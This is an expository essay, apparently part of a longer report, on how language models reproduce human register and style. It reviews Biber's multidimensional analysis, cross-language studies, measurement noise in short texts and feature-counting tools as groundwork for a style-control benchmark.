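A standard error measures how uncertain an average is, and it shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose the difference between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model is off by 5 points on average. With 100 texts, the standard error is 10 ÷ √100, or 1, so the normalised shift is 5. With 400 texts, the standard error is 0.5 and the normalised shift is 10, although the model's writing hasn't changed. Normalised shifts can rank models that continued the same texts, but a value of 10 doesn't mean that a model strayed ten times as far as people do.

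Most models made the texts more informational on the first dimension, more explicit in their reference on the third, and less abstract on the fifth. Shifts on the third dimension were the most consistent, and many were very large. The models stayed close to human writing on the second and sixth dimensions.

GPT-4o's habits in the table above would produce two of these shifts. Nominalisations and phrasal coordination raise a text's score for elaborated reference, and fewer passives make it less abstract. This suggests that a model can score as more explicit without identifying anything more precisely. For example, "the implementation and evaluation of improvements" contains three nominalisations and a coordinated pair, but a reader can't tell from it what was improved.

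The direction of the shift on the third dimension is slightly uncertain. Milička and colleagues label the ends of that scale the opposite way round from Biber, but they calculated the scores with software that reproduces his analysis. If they relied on their own labels to interpret the scores, the models shifted towards situation-dependent reference. The extra nominalisations that Reinhart and colleagues found make the reported direction more plausible but don't prove it.

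A small average shift can also hide larger changes that cancel out. In most of the registers that Nieth and colleagues studied, models used fewer past tense verbs and more present participial clauses than people did. Both features count towards the narrative dimension. If a model's use of past tense verbs were one standard deviation below the human average and its use of participial clauses were one above, its narrative score would still match the human average.

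Milička and colleagues repeated the experiment in Czech, using eight dimensions from an earlier analysis of Czech texts. Models seem to reproduce register less well in Czech than in English. To get one figure per model, the researchers took the square root of the sum of the squared shifts on all the dimensions. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall shift of nearly 40, only slightly below those of the worst models in English. The figures for the two languages aren't strictly comparable, because equal shifts on eight dimensions instead of six would raise the total by about 15 percent, and the standard errors depend on the number of texts in each language. But some models missed the human style on all eight Czech dimensions, whereas none missed it on all six in English, and others could not produce usable Czech at all.

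### Base models often come closer

The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts in English. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also did well, especially on the third dimension, where most other models did badly. Reinhart and colleagues likewise found that the Llama 3 base models used most features at nearly human rates, while their instruction-tuned versions did not. Because both versions of each model had the same pretraining, they conclude that the noun-heavy style comes largely from instruction tuning rather than from the choice of pretraining texts.

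Milička and colleagues gave base models and instruction-tuned models slightly different tasks. The base models were given only the text to continue. The instruction-tuned models tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it, so they were also instructed to continue it and to write at least five thousand words. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model may come from that instruction.

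On some texts, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 completely failed to reproduce the register. Its continuations clustered around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth. In Biber's study, academic prose averaged about −15 on the first, and even professional letters and editorials averaged less than 4 on the fourth. Whichever of these texts it was continuing, Llama seems to have defaulted to a single style that was denser and used "must", "will" and "if" more than any ordinary register.

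A model's default style also depends on its system prompt. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with their own short system prompt and once with the long one that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one. A tester who reports a model's default style therefore also has to report the system prompt.

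More training can weaken the habits that instruction tuning creates. *LLM style*, an annotated reading list, describes a 2025 experiment in which Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko trained models on a corpus of tweets. This made the models' tweets much more like people's on Biber's features. The experiment covered only one register, and an ordinary user can't retrain a model for each new kind of text.

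### Writing from a description

A model that continues a text can copy the patterns already in it. If the opening has 40 contractions per thousand words, the model can keep up that rate without using any information about who is talking to whom. A model that gets only a description, such as "two sisters discuss a holiday while cooking", has no text to copy, so this kind of prompt tests whether it can choose suitable patterns itself, such as the many contractions people use in that situation.

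A model can be good at continuing a text but bad at writing one from a description. Base models have learned to continue text but tend not to follow instructions, so Nieth and colleagues left them out of their study of writing from descriptions. A description also leaves more open than a passage to be continued. For example, a description of a conversation between sisters may not specify whether they are joking or quarrelling. If the model's version has them joking and the human text has them quarrelling, the language will differ even if it suits the scene the model wrote.

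*AI-generated vs human-authored texts* (Sardinha, 2024) compared GPT's texts with people's spoken and written texts on Biber's first five dimensions. The GPT texts generally did not resemble their human counterparts, and the dimension scores distinguished the two fairly easily. Nieth and colleagues object that Sardinha used one generic prompt for each register. People's letters vary partly because people have different things to say to different readers, and a model that writes every letter from the same prompt lacks that source of variation.

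Nieth and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each text, using information about a human text from the same register. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages, occupations, location and topics. For a story, it gave a suggestion from an online writing forum; for a news article, a one-sentence summary; for a wikiHow guide, the title and headline; and for the introduction to a conference paper, the title and abstract. Because an abstract is itself academic prose, a model can imitate it as well as draw information from it.

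Seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, wrote texts of about 400 words in each register. The study compared 600 texts by each model with 600 by people, representing each text as a list of 67 standardised feature rates.

### Measuring the distance between two collections

To turn the comparison into one number, Nieth and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from the similarity of two texts, x and y:

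k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of rates. The similarity is 1 if the lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ controls how quickly it falls, and the researchers set it from the median distance between human texts in the register. The squared discrepancy is then:

MMD² = average k among human texts + average k among model texts − 2 × average k between human and model texts

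If people and the model produce the same mix of texts, a human text is about as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the result is close to 0.

A small invented example shows why this is better than comparing averages. Suppose there is one feature and σ is 1. Two human texts score −1 and 1, and two model texts both score 0, so both averages are 0. Counting each text's comparison with itself, the average similarity is 0.57 among the human texts, 1 among the model texts, and 0.61 between the two collections. The squared discrepancy is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or 0.35. It is above zero because the human texts vary and the model texts don't, a difference that comparing averages would miss.

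Two samples of human texts also differ slightly by chance. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of 600 human texts from the same register and found squared discrepancies of up to about 0.0025. Every model had a larger discrepancy from the human texts in every register. The table shows which models came closest, how varied their texts were, and how often a simple classifier could tell human texts from model texts using only the 67 features.

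| Register | Closest models | Variety compared with people's texts | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Qwen 3 | Higher | 98.8% |
| Introductions to conference papers | Apertus 70B | Lower for most models | 95.1% |
| wikiHow guides | Apertus 70B | Lower | 92.0% |
| Stories | Qwen 3 | Lower | 92.3% |
| BBC news | Qwen 3 | Lower | 95.4% |

The models' ranking varied by register, and larger models did not always rank higher. The Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, beat both 70-billion-parameter models in three of the five registers. An average over all registers would hide these differences.

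The results did not depend much on the wording of the prompt. The models stayed in the same order across four other wordings of the conversation prompt. Adding one to three human texts as examples usually helped only slightly, but it brought Llama 3.1 8B's stories and news much closer to people's. Even with examples, no model reached the human range.

The models matched people least closely in conversation, where all seven produced less involved text than people did, as measured on Biber's first dimension. In academic writing, text from every model except Apertus tended to be more narrative than people's. In the wikiHow guides and stories, people tended to use more of the modals, "if" clauses and other features that Biber counts as overt persuasion.

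### Which human texts are the standard?

A limit of 0.0025 is very strict, because both human samples come from the same collection. All the human news articles came from the BBC, which has its own house style, but the prompt told the model it was writing for a British newspaper. Articles by journalists at *The Guardian* might well fall outside the range too. The results show that the models differ from these particular collections, but other human writers in the register might still produce such texts.

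A further problem with the comparison for conversation is that the models were writing dialogue, while the people in the corpus were actually talking to each other. A playwright's dialogue would probably also be less involved than a transcript of real talk, since a playwright has time to plan and rarely includes every "I mean" and "you know". Nieth and colleagues would need conversations that people wrote from the same prompts to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task.

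Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study that comes closer to this. Its 500 human texts were example letters, reviews, reports and similar pieces from English textbooks and exam materials, and an older version of ChatGPT wrote a counterpart to each. The study compared them on a dimension much like Biber's first, with contractions and the pronouns "I" and "you" at one end and nominalisations, long words and prepositions at the other. ChatGPT's texts were less personal in nearly every register. Most of the texts in both sets are artificial, so the artificial setting can't fully explain this difference. The gap was small for essays, reports and CVs, which people also write impersonally.

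One of ChatGPT's informal letters begins "Zoos have always sparked a controversial debate" and continues like an essay. Sardinha uses the term "register metamorphosis" for texts like this, which look like one register but have the linguistic features of another. The textbook examples average only 214 words, which makes the score of any single text unreliable, but averages over dozens of letters are less affected.

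How closely a model matches human register also depends on the skill of the human writers it is compared with. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compares model texts with expert writing and with student reports from before such models were common. Features typical of the students included contractions, first-person pronouns, and words such as "well" and "anyway", which earlier research had found to be more common among novices than experts. A model that leaves these out writes less like a student, but readers of statistical reports may prefer that.

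### Variety within a register

Nieth and colleagues measured variety by adding up the variances of the 67 standardised features. Human texts total about 67 because standardising gives each feature a variance of 1. The models' totals were mostly lower, although Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were within the human range for academic writing. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025) also reports more variation in human writing, and adds that newer models resemble one another in how much their texts vary.

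Conversation is the only register in which the models' texts vary more than people's. A few rare features could be responsible. All the models overused pied piping, as in "the house in which she grew up", which people seldom use in conversation. Human speakers vary little in how often they use it, so its standard deviation is small and a few extra uses by a model produce large standardised scores. If a feature varied four times as widely among the models' conversations as among people's, it would contribute 16 to the total instead of 1. Five such features would push the total above 67 even if the conversations were otherwise identical. A high total is therefore not good evidence that a model captures the variety of human conversation.

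These measures also leave out variety of content, so a set of stories could match the human range of pronouns and past tense verbs while repeating the same names and settings. According to *LLM style*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models and found that nearly 90 percent contained stock elements, such as the names Elias and Mara or a lighthouse setting.

### Models of 2026

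The models in the studies by Reinhart, Milička and Nieth are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may not write more like people, though, since neither larger size nor a later release date reliably brought the tested models closer to human registers.

The most recent evidence suggests that language models still differ from human writers in register. Clark, Martin and Mahowald's *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026) compared nine frontier and near-frontier models with human writers. It measured features that make sentences hard to process, which differ from Biber's list but overlap with those he associates with informational text. All nine models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that usually need a living one, as in "the report argues". In conversation, most also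 used more stacked nouns, such as "hospital staff training budget", and put related words farther apart.

Clark and colleagues suggest that training for mathematics, code and reasoning rewards dense text rather than successful communication. To test this, they trained a model with a penalty for length, and its language became less like people's. This shows that pressure to be brief can have this effect, but not that it caused the style of the nine models.

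*Register alignment of ChatGPT generated academic texts* (2026) reports that ChatGPT largely reproduces the register patterns of journal articles but not those of textbooks, especially in biology. Both registers convey information, but textbooks also have to guide a learner. A model with a single dense academic style could therefore match journal articles without having learned to adapt its writing to the reader.

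### Human-like but hard to control, or the reverse

None of these studies tests whether a model follows a graded request, such as "slightly more formal" or "much more formal". The invented scores below show why that is a separate ability. Two models each write a letter to a friend and then revise it. A tester scores each version on Biber's first dimension, where personal letters by people average between 15 and 20.

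| | No request about style | "Slightly chattier" | "Chattier" | "Much chattier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 17 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Model B | 2 | 8 | 15 | 24 |

Model A writes a typical personal letter but doesn't adjust its style when the user asks. Model B starts with something closer to a business letter but adjusts its style in proportion to each request. Model A would score higher in a study of human-likeness, and model B would score higher on a style-control benchmark.

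Base models are the nearest real equivalent of model A. They often come closest to human registers, but if a user tells one to be chattier, it may just continue the text of the instruction. The user can still change its style by giving it a chattier text to continue.

Gemma 3 12B is more like model B. It was outside the human range in all five of Nieth and colleagues' registers, but it controlled single attributes well in the experiment on pairs such as humour and persuasiveness. The comparison is loose, because those attributes are not Biber's dimensions and an LLM judge ranked the texts.

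Register studies show a model's default register and how widely its register varies. A model that writes highly involved conversations and highly informational articles can produce both ends of the first dimension, but it may not be able to produce a level in between when a user asks for one, or move a given passage along the dimension without changing its content.

If a model would drift toward the requested style without being asked, that drift can distort its benchmark score. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that, even when asked for minimal edits to people's essays, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. When people revised essays, the frequency of each word class typically changed by less than 5 percent.

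Suppose that 10 percent of the words in an essay are pronouns, and a model asked only for minimal edits replaces 40 percent of them with nouns. Pronouns fall by 4 percentage points and nouns rise by 4, so the Heylighen-Dewaele formality score rises by (4 + 4) ÷ 2, or 4 points. On the scale in Chang and colleagues' benchmark, this is a rise of about 0.14, within the range they call "slightly more formal". A tester who had asked for slightly more formal text would therefore credit the model for a change it makes without being asked, while the same change would count against it if the tester had asked for slightly less formal text.

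## Are register dimensions a sound standard for style control?

Biber derived his dimensions from 67 features he chose and 481 British texts, most of the written ones from 1961. Anyone who uses the dimensions to judge a language model in 2026 assumes that they apply to other texts too, which linguists have questioned. Testers have further reason for doubt because benchmark texts are often short and users ask for qualities, such as humour and clarity, that Biber's features don't capture.

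### Other texts, other names

Two studies of English novels show how much the dimensions depend on the texts and the analyst. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) compares Biber's 2008 analysis of 185 nineteenth- and twentieth-century novels with Egbert's 2012 analysis of 100 texts by ten famous nineteenth-century authors. In both, the first dimension runs from an "oral" style, marked by verbs, adverbs and clauses, to a "literate" style, marked by nouns, adjectives and prepositions. Both also have a dimension that contrasts past tense verbs and third-person pronouns with the present tense and "you", and one that runs from concrete action to abstract description. This last dimension has no direct counterpart outside fiction.

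The details are less stable. In Biber's 2008 analysis, present tense verbs, verbs of communication and the pronouns "I" and "you" helped to define the oral end of the first dimension. In Egbert's 2012 analysis, they marked the dialogue end of the narrative dimension, opposite narration. If a model adds dialogue to a story, the story moves on both dimensions by the 2008 analysis, but mainly on the narrative one by the 2012 analysis. Biber also called his first dimension "interactional versus informational", while Egbert called his "thought presentation versus description".

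Even the first dimension of Biber's general studies has had three names. Emmrich (2025), in *A scale of conceptual orality and literacy*, points out that Biber called it "interactive vs. edited text" in 1986, "involved vs. informational production" in 1988 and, with Conrad, "oral vs. literate discourse" in 2009. The name doesn't enter the calculation of scores, but it matters a good deal if a tester puts it into a prompt. A model asked for "more edited" text might correct the spelling, which would not move the text towards the informational end.

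Emmrich prefers to begin with a theory. In the 1980s, Peter Koch and Wulf Oesterreicher proposed a scale from immediacy, as in a phone call with a friend, to distance, as in a newspaper article. Other linguists worked out which features of German should mark immediacy, and Emmrich tested a selection of them on 24 historical texts. Some didn't help tell the two kinds of text apart, and parentheses tended to occur with the wrong set of features. So an analyst who begins with a theory still has to check how features behave in real texts. Another linguist, Raible, concluded that this approach and Biber's, though very different, put genres in a comparable order, which helps Biber's case.

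The broad contrast between oral and literate language has held up well across studies. Biber and Egbert report that it is usually the first dimension found, even in studies of speech alone or writing alone. Among research articles, for instance, theoretical philosophy lies towards the oral end and quantitative biology and physics towards the literate end. Most of these studies follow Biber's procedure and count similar features, so they aren't wholly independent replications.

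Some of the contrast is also arithmetic. If nouns take up 50 more words in every thousand, the other word classes together must take up 50 fewer. But which classes shrink depends on how people write. Adjectives and prepositions usually become more frequent along with nouns, while pronouns, verbs and adverbs become less frequent.

### Features that vary together and features that separate registers

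The dimensions could be an artifact of factor analysis. Egbert and Biber (2018) tested this in *Do all roads lead to Rome?* by applying factor analysis and canonical discriminant analysis to the same collection of web texts. Factor analysis does not use the texts' register labels, whereas canonical discriminant analysis uses them to find the combinations of features that best separate the registers.

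The two methods can easily disagree. In a collection of product reviews and personal letters, some texts of both kinds might tell a story. Past tense verbs and third-person pronouns would both be more common in those texts, so factor analysis would group them into a narrative factor. If stories were equally common in both registers, discriminant analysis would give that factor no weight, because it wouldn't help to tell a review from a letter. Conversely, a single feature that occurred in nearly every review and no letters would separate the registers almost perfectly, but it couldn't form a factor by itself.

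Egbert and Biber hypothesised that the methods would nevertheless produce similar results, because the purposes of a text explain both which features occur together and how registers differ. Agreement would be evidence that the dimensions aren't artefacts of factor analysis, but not that the analyst had counted the right features, since both methods use the same counts.

Discriminant analysis suits requests for a particular register, such as "Turn this into a news report," because it measures whether the result resembles news more than other registers. A dimension score is better for requests to move a text along a scale, such as "Make this less involved."

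Evert and Neumann (2025) accept that factor analysis finds the major dimensions, but argue that it can't detect finer patterns, such as the difference between original and translated texts. They propose a geometric method that uses some information about the labels. This matters for style control because a request for "slightly more formal" text may call for a change much smaller than the difference between two registers.

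A benchmark can detect smaller shifts along a dimension than a corpus study can, because it compares two versions of the same text, and differences of topic and author largely cancel out. But pairing the texts doesn't help if the dimensions don't measure the change. If a model replaces "kids" with "children", a reader may notice, but Biber's features capture little more than the increase in word length.

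### Dimensions in other languages

In his 1995 book, Biber compared English with Korean, Somali and Nukulaelae Tuvaluan, a language of a small Pacific atoll. The chapter *Multi-Dimensional analyses of the four languages* interprets each language's dimensions separately. By 2014 he had enough studies to propose that two dimensions may be universal, the oral-literate contrast and the contrast between narrative and other texts. Biber and Egbert repeat the proposal and add that every study also finds dimensions specific to its language or kind of text.

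Two large analyses of other European languages give the proposal qualified support. *Dimensions of Register Variation in Contemporary German* (Costa and Berber Sardinha) covers about 3,000 texts from 52 registers. *Multi-Dimensional Analysis of Czech* (Cvrček, 2018) provides counts of 137 features in 3,428 chunks of text, from which Cvrček and his colleagues derived eight dimensions. In their slides, *Multi-dimensional analysis of Czech*, they match some of these dimensions with Biber's two candidates.

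| | English | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features at the outset | 67 | 65 | 137 |
| Dimensions | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Oral versus literate | Involved versus informational | Processuality versus reification; involved versus informational | Dynamic versus static; spontaneous versus prepared |
| Narrative versus non-narrative | Narrative versus non-narrative | Narrative discourse | Prospective versus retrospective |
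| Example of a language-specific dimension | | Evidentiality | Polythematic versus monothematic |

Biber's first dimension for English corresponds to two dimensions in both German and Czech. In German, one depends on particles, discourse markers and other signs of spontaneous language, and is highest in conversation. The other depends on "I", "you", questions and commands, and is highest in song lyrics, TV series and comedy, whose writers had time to plan. An English speaker who asks for a "chattier" text could want either quality. A German benchmark could test these qualities separately, but Biber's dimension combines them.

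The split may reflect the languages or the analysts' choices. The Czech slides suggest the spoken data and the wide gap between standard and everyday Czech as possible causes. The list of features could also contribute. A factor needs several features that vary together, so particles are more likely to form their own dimension if the analyst counts many kinds of them. In *From extra- to intratextual characteristics*, Cvrček and his colleagues say they had to make distinctive decisions about the corpus, the features and the number of dimensions because there was so little earlier quantitative work on Czech registers.

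The match between Czech and English is also looser than the table implies. The Czech National Corpus' *Multidimensional analysis of Czech* reports that past tense verbs load at 0.98 and third-person pronouns at 0.78 on the "dynamic" end of the first dimension. In English, these are the main signs of narrative, not of speech. Czech narrative novels therefore share the dynamic end with private letters and web forums, whereas English fiction lies near the middle of Biber's first dimension.

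Dimensions with the same name can also differ between languages. German and English (Biber's fourth dimension) both have one called "overt expression of persuasion". The English dimension consists largely of modals, "if" clauses and verbs such as "urge", while the German one includes abstract nouns, relative pronouns and reflexive pronouns. Horoscopes and political speeches score highest on the German dimension. If a tester translated an English prompt into German and scored the answers on the dimension with the same name, the scores would measure a different kind of writing.

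Evidentiality, the marking of where information comes from, is a dimension of German register variation with no close English equivalent. German journalists can use a verb form called the first subjunctive to show that they are reporting someone's claim without vouching for it. In Costa and Berber Sardinha's example from a news broadcast, a minister states that the Security Council "habe" (has) confirmed a position, instead of the ordinary "hat". TV news and newspapers score high on this dimension, and recipes and legal documents score low. A benchmark based only on English dimensions would not detect when a model turns reported claims into plain assertions.

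### Tweets and encyclopedias in 60 languages

Researchers can compare registers across many more languages if they give up dimensions. In *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, Li, Dunn and Nini (2022) collected tweets, Wikipedia articles and general web pages in each language. They divided each collection into samples of 10,000 words and compared the frequencies of 5,000 common words or short character sequences. They treated two samples as similar if these had nearly the same order of frequency in both.

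In all 60 languages, tweets and Wikipedia articles formed distinct groups. As a check, Li and colleagues used the similarity of two samples to predict whether they came from the same collection. The predictions were at least 88 percent accurate in every language and at least 95 percent accurate in 49 of them. The researchers conclude that register variation is universal.

Their results are good evidence that the situation affects language in much the same way across very different languages. They don't show that the same dimensions exist in those languages, because the method measures how similar whole samples are and doesn't identify groups of features. The researchers expect those groups to differ between languages. Topic may also account for some of the differences between samples. For example, one of the English items is "civi", as in "civilization", which is probably more common in an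 encyclopedia than in tweets.

The web pages were less consistent across languages. They overlapped with Wikipedia in English and Hindi, resembled tweets more in Amharic, and formed a separate group in Tagalog. A multilingual benchmark that used "web text" as its human standard would therefore compare models against a different mix of registers in each language.

Biber's 1988 corpus contains no web pages, emails or tweets, but later researchers have extended his method to them. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Berber Sardinha that covered blogs, microblogs, workplace emails, discussion posts, reader feedback and online newspaper columns. They also cite a Czech comparison that found a wider range of registers in a carefully designed corpus than in one collected automatically from the web. The choice of corpus therefore affects any benchmark that sets its scale by the range of its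 human texts. If a web corpus covers only half the real range of involvement, the same rewrite moves a text twice as far on the benchmark's scale as it would on a scale covering the full range.

### How short can a text be?

Nieth and colleagues treat Biber's features as stable from about 400 tokens, but many benchmark texts are far shorter. A simple calculation shows why this is a problem. Suppose private verbs such as "think" occur 20 times per thousand words on average, and real differences between texts have a standard deviation of 10 per thousand. Even if a writer's habits stay the same, the number of private verbs varies by chance from one passage to the next. If occurrences are independent, the standard deviation of the count is roughly the square root of the expected count.

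| Words in the text | Expected private verbs | Chance variation, per 1,000 words | Share of variance from real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 33% |
| 400 | 8 | 7 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 3 | 91% |

In a 100-word text, chance variation is larger than the real differences. At 400 words, chance still accounts for a third of the variance, so 400 is only a reasonable compromise. Reporting rates per 100 words instead of per thousand doesn't reduce this variation. Costa and Berber Sardinha use rates per 100 because their shortest text has 100 words, but one extra particle changes that text's standardised score by the same amount with either unit.

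Dimension scores are more robust than single features, because some of the chance variation cancels out when many features are added up. If every feature were as noisy as private verbs, a 100-word text's score on the 28-feature first dimension would have a chance standard deviation of 1.4 × √28, or about 7.5 points. Biber's registers span more than fifty points on that dimension, so even a short message could be placed roughly on the scale. On the six-feature persuasion dimension, the figure would be about 3.5 points, but the registers span only about eight, so a tester could learn very little from the persuasion score of a single 100-word email.

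However, a benchmark that only has to judge the model doesn't need to score every email accurately. The average persuasion score of 50 such emails has a standard deviation due to chance of 3.5 ÷ √50, or about 0.5 points. The average is therefore precise enough to show whether the model usually moves in the requested direction, though not which emails it got wrong. Li and colleagues similarly combine tweets into samples of 10,000 words.

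Isobelle Clarke and Jack Grieve used a method designed for short texts in their 2019 study of Donald Trump's Twitter account. A single contraction in a 20-word tweet gives a rate of 50 per thousand words, so rates in texts this short show little more than whether a feature is present. Clarke and Grieve therefore recorded only whether each feature was present. They then used multiple correspondence analysis, a counterpart of factor analysis for categorical data, to find which features tended to appear in the same tweets. They interpreted the main patterns as conversational, campaigning, engaged and advisory styles.

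This analysis can find dimensions in texts of a sentence or two, but they are not Biber's dimensions. A pattern called "campaigning" on one politician's account can't serve as a standard for a model that writes customer emails, so a tester would have to repeat the analysis on suitable short texts written by people. A longer text also has more chances to contain any given feature, so if a model makes a message longer as well as chattier, some new features will appear only because there are more words. A tester can limit this effect by comparing texts of similar length.

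### Is personal style a matter of register?

Users also ask models to imitate particular authors. Under Biber and Conrad's definitions, this is style rather than register, so register dimensions seem to be the wrong standard. Jack Grieve disagreed in 2023, arguing that authors' personal styles are small differences of register. On this view, one columnist may use more pronouns than another because she more often addresses her readers or tells stories about people, rather than because she prefers pronouns.

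The novels that Biber and Egbert discuss fit this argument. Henry James, Louisa May Alcott and Mark Twain tend towards the oral end of the first dimension, and Herman Melville and Rudyard Kipling towards the literate end, so the features that separate conversation from academic prose also separate novelists. What a novelist is doing, such as writing dialogue or describing a scene, explains these differences better than the audience does. E. M. Forster's *A Room with a View*, in which characters talk to one another, is nearly as oral as the children's book *The House at Pooh Corner*. The most informational of the 185 novels is another children's book, *Tarka the Otter*, which describes an otter moving through a landscape.

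The novels can't settle the question, though, because each author chose both the subject and the wording. A better test would have several authors write the same scene for the same reader and purpose. If their scores still differed as much as the novels' did, personal habit would be the better explanation. If the differences nearly disappeared, Grieve would be right about most of them.

If he is right, register dimensions can measure part of an author's style, and a tester can use them to detect a failed imitation, such as a "Melville" that comes out as oral as Twain. A high score would prove less, since a model could match Melville's rate of prepositional phrases without writing a sentence that any reader would take for his. Differences between authors are also probably smaller than differences between registers. Li and colleagues cite authorship research suggesting that two people writing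 in the same situation usually produce more similar language than one person writing in two situations.

### What users request and what people write

A good argument for ignoring the dimensions when choosing what to test is that they don't cover what users ask for, such as clear explanations and funny speeches. Few people ask for more nominalisations, and a model could control all six dimensions precisely without being able to write a funny speech.

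The dimensions can be obscure even to native speakers. In *Register in Czech*, Marklová, Buchmüller and colleagues (2023) wanted people to rate situations on the first two Czech dimensions. Pilot participants didn't understand when asked whether a situation was "dynamic or static", so the researchers asked about subjectivity and interactivity instead. In the main study, 107 people rated situations such as chatting with a flatmate or writing a Wikipedia article. Their ratings were closer to the dynamic and spontaneous ends for speech and for situations in which the other person had a first name instead of a title and surname.

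This suggests that people recognise the situations behind a dimension even when they don't understand its name. A tester could therefore ask for a text "as if you were chatting with a flatmate" and use the dimension only to score the result. But Marklová and colleagues asked for ratings of situations, not texts, so their study doesn't show that people notice the difference in the language itself.

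The argument for using evidence from human writing is that people can ask for things no writer could produce, so a list of popular requests can't show which failures are due to the model.

Evidence from texts written by people can mislead too. Across the 185 novels, scores on the oral-literate and narrative dimensions correlate at only −0.19, and Biber and Egbert conclude that authors can choose their position on each independently. But they plot 15 of the novels and remark that hardly any have large scores on both dimensions; the only one that does is *Tarka the Otter*.

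Chance could easily explain this gap. Suppose the two dimensions are unrelated and a fifth of all novels score at the extreme on each. Then 4 percent of novels are extreme on both, and 36 percent on at least one. Even if Biber and Egbert had picked all 15 from that 36 percent, we would expect only one or two to be extreme on both. If a tester concluded from the plot that prose cannot be both involved and strongly narrative, they would excuse a model for failing at something a good novelist might manage.

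The two views conflict only if a benchmark has to rely on one source of evidence. Users are the better source for choosing which attributes to test, and people's writing is better for judging how hard a request is and which side effects are normal.

However, past writing should not determine what counts as a good answer. Official documents are the most informational register in Biber's corpus, but a tax office may want a letter that addresses the taxpayer as "you" and explains the bill as a friend would. Such letters are rare, so the task is probably difficult, but a benchmark should not lower a model's score for succeeding at it.

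## How can a benchmark be built on register evidence?

Building a benchmark that draws on both users' requests and human writing takes seven steps:

1. Define the attribute.
2. Find its features in a corpus of human texts.
3. Estimate how it varies with other attributes in each register.
4. Sort the requests into common, rare and unattested combinations.
5. Have people attempt the same requests as the model.
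6. Score the results with at least two unlike methods.
7. Report how far the model's error exceeds people's.

The running example for these steps has two attributes, involvement and narrativity, and two registers, news articles and personal letters. All its numbers are invented.

### Defining the attributes

In the example, involvement is a text's position on Biber's first dimension and narrativity is its position on the second. The definition should also list what the attribute excludes, as Bean and colleagues recommend in their checklist. Involvement excludes slang, warmth and humour.

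The prompts need ordinary words, such as "chattier" and "less of a story", and the tester has to check that these words fit the attribute's definition. Readers could rank human-written articles from least to most chatty. If their ranking correlates only weakly with the articles' involvement scores, the tester needs a different word or a different attribute.

A request can specify either a level on a scale or a kind of text to imitate. Argamon describes both approaches in older software for generating text. Users of Iconoclast, which wrote summaries of medical information, could set the sentence length and the frequency of passives and pronouns, or choose a preset such as "broadsheet" or "tabloid". A system by Paiva and Evans instead imitated a collection of texts. It tried many settings to find which choices made its output more like the collection, then favoured those. The example uses levels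 because a test of resemblance can't show whether a model distinguishes "slightly chattier" from "much chattier".

The tester must also decide which deviations from the target count as errors, since a large drop in narrativity satisfies the instruction "no more of a story" but not "slightly less of a story."

### Counting features in human texts

The tester collects 1,000 news articles and 1,000 personal letters, each at least 400 words long because feature rates are unreliable in shorter texts. The texts should predate chatbots, to avoid counting model-written texts as human. Nieth and colleagues used only texts from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 for this reason. They also cut the human and model texts to the same length. To decide how many texts they needed, they compared pairs of human samples of increasing size. The distance between the samples fell sharply up to 400 texts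 and slowly after that, and they chose 600.

Several free programs count the features. The Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT) is Andrea Nini's reconstruction of Biber's program. pybiber (for Python) and pseudobibeR (for R) count the same features using existing software for grammatical analysis. *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* presents a tool that counts more features, including emoji, question tags and politeness markers such as "would you mind". *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents BiberPlus, which counts features by rule, and Neurobiber, a neural network that predicts which features BiberPlus would find.

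| Tool | Features | Main use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | Biber's 67 | Reproducing the 1988 counts | Some features need correction by hand |
| pybiber | Biber's 67 | Counting features and scoring texts on Biber's dimensions | Depends on the underlying grammatical analysis |
| pseudobibeR | Biber's 67 | Counting features in R | Unreliable for irregular spelling and punctuation |
| MFTE | 74, plus over 70 optional ones | Features missing from Biber's list, with published accuracy figures | Doesn't run the factor analysis |
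| BiberPlus | 96 | Exact counts, or presence in each stretch of text | Slower than Neurobiber |
| Neurobiber | 96 | Very large collections, at about 117,000 tokens a second | Reports only whether a feature is present |

Neurobiber matches BiberPlus's output with an F1 score of 0.97, averaged over the features. This score does not measure agreement with a linguist's judgement, so Neurobiber has presumably learned BiberPlus's mistakes too.

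The choice of tool can change the results. MAT counts "on the other hand" as a single linking expression, while the MFTE also counts its preposition, adjective and noun. The MFTE's developers cite a 2021 comparison of three taggers on four features, which found differences large enough to change a study's conclusions. The tester should therefore use one tool throughout, though even this doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If people write "dont" in their letters and the tool recognises only "don't", it will underestimate how involved their writing is, while still counting the contractions of a model that punctuates correctly.

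The tester can score the texts on Biber's published dimensions or derive new ones from the corpus, and pybiber can do both. New dimensions fit the texts better but may not match the attribute the tester wants to measure. When Alkiek and colleagues applied principal components analysis to a corpus of web pages, the second component resembled Biber's involved-informational dimension, but the first mixed narrative features with expressions of opinion. A tester who used that first component to measure narrativity would partly measure opinion. The example therefore uses Biber's published dimensions.

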